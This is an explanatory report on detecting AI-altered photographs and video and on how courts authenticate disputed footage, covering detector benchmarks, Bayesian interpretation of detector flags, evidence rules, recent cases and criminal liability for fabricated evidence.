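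Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, note that traditional localization methods often fail in this situation. A redrawn picture may instead carry a trace across its whole area, which a detector for fully generated images can pick up. They tested such detectors on edited photographs and measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered picture scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

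On one large collection, the best detector from Pandolfini and colleagues reached 0.86 and an older design reached 0.64. But for four of the programs used to make that collection, the filled area averaged 56% of the picture, far more than a person in the background of a security video would cover. Pandolfini and colleagues claim reliable detection only for medium and large edits and for redrawn pictures. These detectors also give one score for the whole picture, so they can't show which part of the scene changed.

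Detectors can learn to find edits made from a typed instruction. *LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 231,000 images that four instruction-based editors produced without a mask. After training on examples from all four, the Mesorch detector reached an average IoU of 77%.

SegFormer, a general network for outlining objects, did equally well without a forensic design. It may have partly learned which objects people tend to edit. The collection contains added, replaced and recoloured objects but no removals, so there is always an edited object to outline. Its masks cover only the requested change. If an editor also altered a face elsewhere in the picture, the scoring would count a correct mark there as an error.

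### Finding altered stretches of time

Some edits change what a person does for a few seconds, and finding those seconds is a useful first step. In *ActivityForensics*, Bao, Luo and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 6,000 altered segments, such as one in which a wave becomes a thumbs-up. VACE, which AINPAINT does not include, produced some of them. The paper's detector returns the start and end times of an altered segment but does not locate the altered region in the picture.

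When training and testing used the same kinds of manipulation, the model reached an average precision of 75%, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed segments. When Bao and colleagues trained it on one group of manipulation methods and tested it on another, its average precision was 70%. With the two groups swapped, it was 41%.

Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026), in *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, used a method that needs no training on altered footage. It measures how much the features of one frame differ from those of the next, d, and compares this with the mean μ and standard deviation s of nearby differences:

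Z = (d − μ)/s

If neighbouring frames usually differ by 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a jump of 0.02 gives Z = 8. The program looks for jumps with Z above 1.5 and d above 0.01, then marks everything between the first and the last.

On 100 videos with a generated segment inserted, the detector found 54% of the fake frames. It also raised a false alarm in 5 of 100 genuine videos. In one of these, a change of light or a jerk of the camera led it to mark 406 frames as fake.

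In the altered videos, 83% of the frames the program marked as fake were fake. That figure depends on the share of fake frames, which was 29% in this test. The program wrongly marked about 4.6% of the genuine frames in the same videos. If its error rates stayed the same on footage with only 1% fake frames, about 11% of the frames it marked would be fake.

### A test on court-style photographs

McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence in the Court System*, tested detectors on pictures chosen to resemble exhibits. Their collection has 720 genuine images and 785 altered or invented ones, all of them surveillance stills, dashcam stills or ordinary photographs. Most of the altered ones came from a single typed request to a consumer tool such as GPT Image 2 or Adobe's Firefly 5. In 136 of the pictures, the alteration removes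 something, such as a person, a vehicle, a road sign or visible damage.

The researchers ran four publicly available detectors with their standard settings and no extra training.

| Detector | Altered images flagged | Genuine images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 47% | 22% | 0.67 |
| UnivFD | 34% | 17% | 0.64 |
| DRCT | 24% | 14% | 0.62 |
| CNNSpot | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.64 |

D3 had the highest AUC but still missed more than half of the altered images. It did worst on dashcam stills, where its AUC was 0.55. Some edits that people had refined by hand got very low scores and went undetected. McConvey and colleagues attribute the poor results to the detectors having been trained mostly on fully generated pictures. A detector trained on local edits might do better, but anyone who downloads one of these four and runs it on an exhibit can expect errors of this size.

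### What a positive result means

The chance that a flagged picture is altered depends on the detector's error rates and on how likely an alteration was before the test. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(altered | flagged) = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the prior probability that the picture was altered, given all the other evidence, r is the share of altered pictures that the detector flags, and f is the share of genuine pictures that it flags.

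If 100 of 1,000 pictures are altered, p is 10%, and D3 would flag about 47 of the altered pictures and about 202 of the 900 genuine ones. Only 47 of the 249 flagged pictures, or 19%, would be altered. The table repeats the calculation for other priors and for an imaginary better detector that flags 80% of altered and 5% of genuine pictures.

| Prior | D3, flagged | D3, not flagged | Better detector, flagged | Better detector, not flagged |
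|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.7% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 19% | 7% | 64% | 2% |
| 50% | 68% | 41% | 94% | 17% |

Each entry is the probability that the picture was altered, given the detector's result. A positive result from the better detector gives a probability of 14% for a picture that nobody had reason to doubt and 94% for one that had a 50% prior probability of alteration. A conflicting picture from a second camera could justify such a high prior. A clean result from D3 lowers a 50% prior only to 41%.

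The examiner must not count the same evidence twice. If a suspiciously smooth wall was the reason for a high prior, and the detector also reacts to smooth walls, its flag adds little. Agreement between two detectors can mislead in the same way, because both may react to the same compression fault. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one alarm in ten unrelated genuine clips is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

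Published error rates also come from other cameras and scenes. An examiner can measure the false-alarm rate for a particular case by running the detector on genuine clips from the same camera, compressed in the same way as the disputed one. This takes dozens of clips, because if the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 20 separate clips would still be 36%. Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 60 clips.

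## Deciding on disputed footage in court

In a US court, the judge decides whether the jury may see a disputed recording, and the jury then decides how much to believe it. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow closely, divide the judge's task into separate questions about the recording, the copy, and any expert who has analysed it.

### From admission to weight

To authenticate a recording under Rule 901, the party offering it must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what that party says it is. The judge doesn't have to be convinced, as long as a reasonable jury could be. A person who saw the events can testify that the video matches them. If nobody saw them, someone can explain how the camera system works, or the party can point to details in the footage that other evidence confirms.

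Security footage often survives only as an exported copy. Rule 1003 admits a duplicate on the same terms as the original, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to admit the copy. If the original no longer exists, Rule 1004 allows other proof of its contents, unless the party offering that proof lost or destroyed the original in bad faith.

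Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert has to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury and the opinion rests on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last requirement can be difficult to meet with detectors of filled regions, since their error rates vary with the camera, the compression and the program used to fill the region. Washington and some other states use the older *Frye* test, under which the relevant scientific community must generally accept a novel method.

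A recording that meets these rules can still carry little weight, because the opposing lawyer can attack it and the jury can disregard it.

Draft civil procedure rules in the Canadian province of Ontario would presume AI-generated material inadmissible if a court finds that someone offered it without disclosing that it was AI-generated, according to Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. This presumption would help only if someone detected the AI content. If a party discloses the use of AI, the court could require details of the system, its training data and the prompts. The province's rules committee has sent the draft to the attorney general, and its chair expected revised text in November 2026.

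### *State v. Amyda*

This Iowa case began when a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. As Brown recounts, the woman recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as the defendant, Max Amyda. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history.

The defence argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. It also argued that the video was a copy of doubtful authenticity, because AI can now produce convincing fakes. The trial judge admitted the video, a jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse, and the state's court of appeals affirmed. The Iowa Supreme Court also affirmed on October 9, 2026, in a decision that was unanimous, according to LexBlog's *Nyemaster Goode*.

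Iowa's rules on authentication and copies resemble the federal ones. The court held that circumstances can authenticate a recording, and that the woman's detailed identification was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what the prosecution claimed. As for the copy, the defence had cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court held that such speculation did not raise a genuine question about the video's authenticity.

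The defence's argument applied to any digital video, so accepting it could have excluded nearly all video evidence. A defendant needs something specific to the recording, such as a second copy that differs or metadata that contradicts the other side's account. But the defence had little to examine without the device or a file history, and the ruling did not remedy that disadvantage.

New York's highest court had reached the opposite result in February 2026. In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court had relied largely on recordings from a hacked security camera to find that a mother failed to protect her daughter from abuse. Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission* reports that the higher court ruled 4–3 that the recordings were inadmissible. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* adds that the majority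 cited the bizarre way the clips had come to light and the long delay before anyone recovered them. The majority held that it was no longer enough for a video to depict a known place accurately, because deepfakes have made such a match more suspect.

The Iowa victim had recognized much more than a room, which may partly explain the difference. Even so, a file with no known history could face a stricter test in New York than in Iowa.

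### Fabricated and enhanced video

Judge Kolakowski noticed the fakes in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* herself. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted them in March 2025 with a request for summary judgment (a decision without a trial). Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* lists nine exhibits that the judge suspected. Berman reports that at a hearing in June, one plaintiff said that some of the witnesses shown had died or that she could not reach them.

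The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. The judge observed, in a passage quoted by eDiscovery Today, that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, arrived only with iOS 18 and required an iPhone 15 Pro. If the metadata was correct, those features could not explain the video's oddities.

The judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not dismiss their case and refer them to the district attorney. In September she dismissed it to show "zero tolerance with attempting to pass deepfakes as evidence", according to Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025). TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that she refused to reconsider in November. Her ruling punished deliberate deception, so it gives little guidance on a convincing forgery that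 a party submits believing it is genuine.

In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington murder case, the defence openly asked to show the jury footage sharpened with AI. A bystander had recorded about 10 seconds of a 2021 shooting on a phone. The original video was already in evidence, Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports. The defence's expert had enhanced it with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

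ZDNET's *In a first of its kind ruling, a US judge bars using* reports that the enhanced version had 16 times as many pixels as the original. Like the inpainting networks described earlier, this kind of enhancement program can add detail learned from other footage.

The defence's expert, a videographer and film-maker, admitted that he had no forensic training, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. Film-makers widely use the Topaz software, but the judge held that the relevant community under *Frye* was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it, as Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains. The judge excluded the enhanced version in March 2024, warning that it could confuse the issues and lead to a "time-consuming trial within a trial", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

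The judge could test the defence's use of AI because the defence had disclosed it. When a party hides an alteration, a *Frye* hearing takes place only if someone else suspects it.

### Missing footage in *United States v. Belt*

In May 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on a recording with obvious gaps. A South Dakota jury had convicted Bailey Belt and his mother of murdering a man. A witness saw them kick him and then run him over with a car. A neighbour's security camera had recorded clips separated by gaps of 24 seconds to more than 22 minutes. One clip showed part of the assault, but the next began almost five minutes later, after the car had gone. The neighbour died before the trial and could not explain the gaps. The defence blamed her niece and suggested that the neighbour might have deleted footage to protect her.

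In *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, Grasz (2026), writing for a two-to-one majority, called authentication a "low bar". The dark car, the voices, the fire, the shouting, the police officer's arrival and the time stamps all matched other evidence. The prosecution did not have to rule out all possible tampering, and the gaps in the footage affected only how much weight the jury should give it. The majority also thought it unlikely that anyone had deleted footage, because gaps appeared even when nothing was happening.

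In the Eighth Circuit case *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, the dissenting judge pointed out that the FBI agent who downloaded the clips knew neither the camera's model nor the app's name. Nobody had established whether the camera recorded continuously or whether the app let its user delete footage. When the court refused to rehear the case in July, a dissenting statement in the order argued that courts should be "more stringent in considering foundation" because of advances in AI video.

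Most of the evidence the majority relied on confirmed what the footage showed. Only the pattern of the gaps helped to judge whether someone had deleted anything. The jury knew about the gaps because the prosecution had marked their lengths, but removing a person by inpainting would have left no gap to mark.

### A second person removed from a shop video

Suppose a shop video shows a man, Reed, taking cash from the till at 21:14. Reed admits it but says a second man stood by the door and threatened him with a knife. The clerk was watching Reed and never looked at the door. The shop's owner exported the clip, and the second man is the owner's nephew. If someone removed the nephew from 8 seconds of video, they would have edited 200 frames at 25 frames a second, and the clock in the corner would still run without a jump.

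The clerk can truthfully confirm the shop, the time, Reed's jacket and everything he does. Her testimony would probably satisfy Rule 901, but it says almost nothing about whether the nephew was there. Bayes' rule, applied earlier to detectors, can also be written in terms of the odds that someone altered the video:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | altered) / P(evidence | unaltered)

The clerk would confirm the clip whether or not someone had removed the nephew from it. If the probability of that is 95% in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the testimony doesn't change the odds of removal. Suppose those odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A camera across the street then turns out to show two men entering the shop. If the chance of finding such footage is 90% when someone has removed the nephew and 2% when nobody has, the ratio is 45 and the odds rise to 5 to 1, a probability of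 about 83%.

*State v. Manning*, an Iowa case from 2025, suggests a better way to question the clerk. A police officer's body camera had recorded a shop's surveillance video. The prosecution explained that the shop had supplied the wrong time stamps and that the detective noticed too late to get the correct footage, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion. Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* reports that the officer's testimony could not authenticate the recording, but the victim's testimony authenticated it up to the second time he hit the ground.

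The Iowa court limited what the witness authenticated to one stretch of time. Reed's lawyer could ask for a similar limit on the area of the picture, since the clerk can vouch for the counter but not the door.

| Rule | How the removal could come to light | How it could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| 901, authentication | Someone who watched the door testifies, or the judge requires an explanation of the export. | The clerk confirms what she saw, and the judge accepts that. |
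| 1003, copies | Reed raises a genuine question, and the recorder still holds the original. | The recorder has overwritten the original, or someone altered the feed before storage. |
| 702, experts | An expert finds the fill with a reliable method. | Compression has destroyed the traces, or the judge excludes the expert. |
| Ontario's draft presumption | The court has already found undisclosed AI content. | Nobody has detected any. |

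Reed's sworn account is at least evidence about the specific clip in dispute, which the *Amyda* defence did not have. A judge could still find it too self-serving to raise a genuine question under Rule 1003. The jury might then weigh his word against a smooth, continuous video without knowing that the question of an original had come up.

### Proposed rules and state law

Draft Federal Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the standard of Rule 702 if a human witness would have to meet that standard to give the same evidence. The federal advisory committee voted eight to one to release the draft for comment, but said this created no presumption in favour of adopting it, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*.

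In Reed's case, this rule could apply to a detector's score, but probably not to the shop video, which the prosecution would offer as an ordinary recording.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) explains that under draft Rule 901(c), a party challenging an item as a deepfake would need evidence sufficient to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally requires. Reed's testimony might be enough to shift that burden. However, wording limited to generative AI might not cover a fill that only copied the real wall from other frames.

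Neither Rule 707 nor Rule 901(c) is in force. The committee took no action on Rule 707 in May 2026 and revised the draft instead, according to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. It had prepared Rule 901(c) but not approved it. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

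Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A careful lawyer might ask the shop owner for the recorder's native file. But a duty that covers only lawyers would not have applied to the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who represented themselves.

### Whether courts need stricter rules

Supporters of stricter rules can point to the shop video. Rule 901 requires little evidence that footage is authentic, and jurors are poor at noticing what someone has removed. The party harmed by the removal may also be unable to get the recorder or pay an expert.

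Some critics of Rule 707 feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with the narrower "computer-generated conclusions".

Opponents object to the breadth of the original wording. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that, taken literally, it would include a computer printout. Other comments called the rule premature or warned of side disputes over admissibility, according to Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026). Existing law was also enough to exclude the enhanced video in *Puloka* and the recordings in *Matter of M.S.*

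Stricter rules would also exclude genuine recordings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recordings are altered, and a stricter rule would exclude 6 of those and 5% of the 990 genuine ones. It would exclude about 50 genuine recordings, or about eight for every altered one it excluded. A crime victim who receives a video from an unknown sender, as in *Amyda*, could easily lose that evidence.

For footage like the shop video, the most useful step is to require the native file, if it exists, and a witness who can explain how the system stores and exports video. Judges can already do this under Rule 901. The dissent in *Belt* cites decisions from several states in which courts heard such evidence about the equipment. Requiring the file and the witness would cost less than having experts dispute every clip.

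### Genuine footage that someone calls fake

Deepfakes give people who falsely deny genuine evidence an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Such denials may become more believable as people learn more about fakes.

In the best-known experiments, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno surveyed more than 15,000 American adults about politicians who dismissed reports of their own scandals as misinformation. The denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but had no clear effect when people had seen it on video. This result may not hold in a trial, because the experiments predate today's video generators and jurors also hear the other side's evidence.

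*Amyda* makes a general denial less useful for keeping a video from an Iowa jury, but a lawyer may still try to make jurors doubt the video after they have seen it. Viewers in the detection studies described earlier wrongly suspected many genuine pictures and clips, so some jurors may be receptive to such doubts.

Rule 901(c) would require a party who claims that footage was altered to present evidence first, which would discourage baseless claims. But a truthful defendant could fail to meet this requirement if a person was erased from the footage without a trace and nobody else saw that person.

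### Criminal liability

In the United States, altering or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Section 1512(c) sets the same maximum for corruptly altering a record to impair its use in an official proceeding. Knowingly lying under oath about a recording can also be perjury.

California prohibits preparing false evidence for use in a legal proceeding. Another California offence covers altering a digital image or video so that someone will face charges or a court will treat the altered version as genuine. In Canada, fabricating evidence with intent to mislead carries up to 14 years in prison. English prosecutors can charge perverting the course of justice, which has a maximum sentence of life in prison. Using altered footage to obtain an insurance payment can be fraud.

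These offences depend on what the person knew and intended. In the shop example, an owner who removed the nephew to protect him from prosecution could be guilty, but the clerk who truthfully confirmed the rest of the video would not be. Someone who asked a program to remove a logo and didn't notice that it also changed a face would normally lack the necessary intent. To convict the owner, prosecutors would have to prove who made the edit and why, and they can't prove either from the altered pixels alone.
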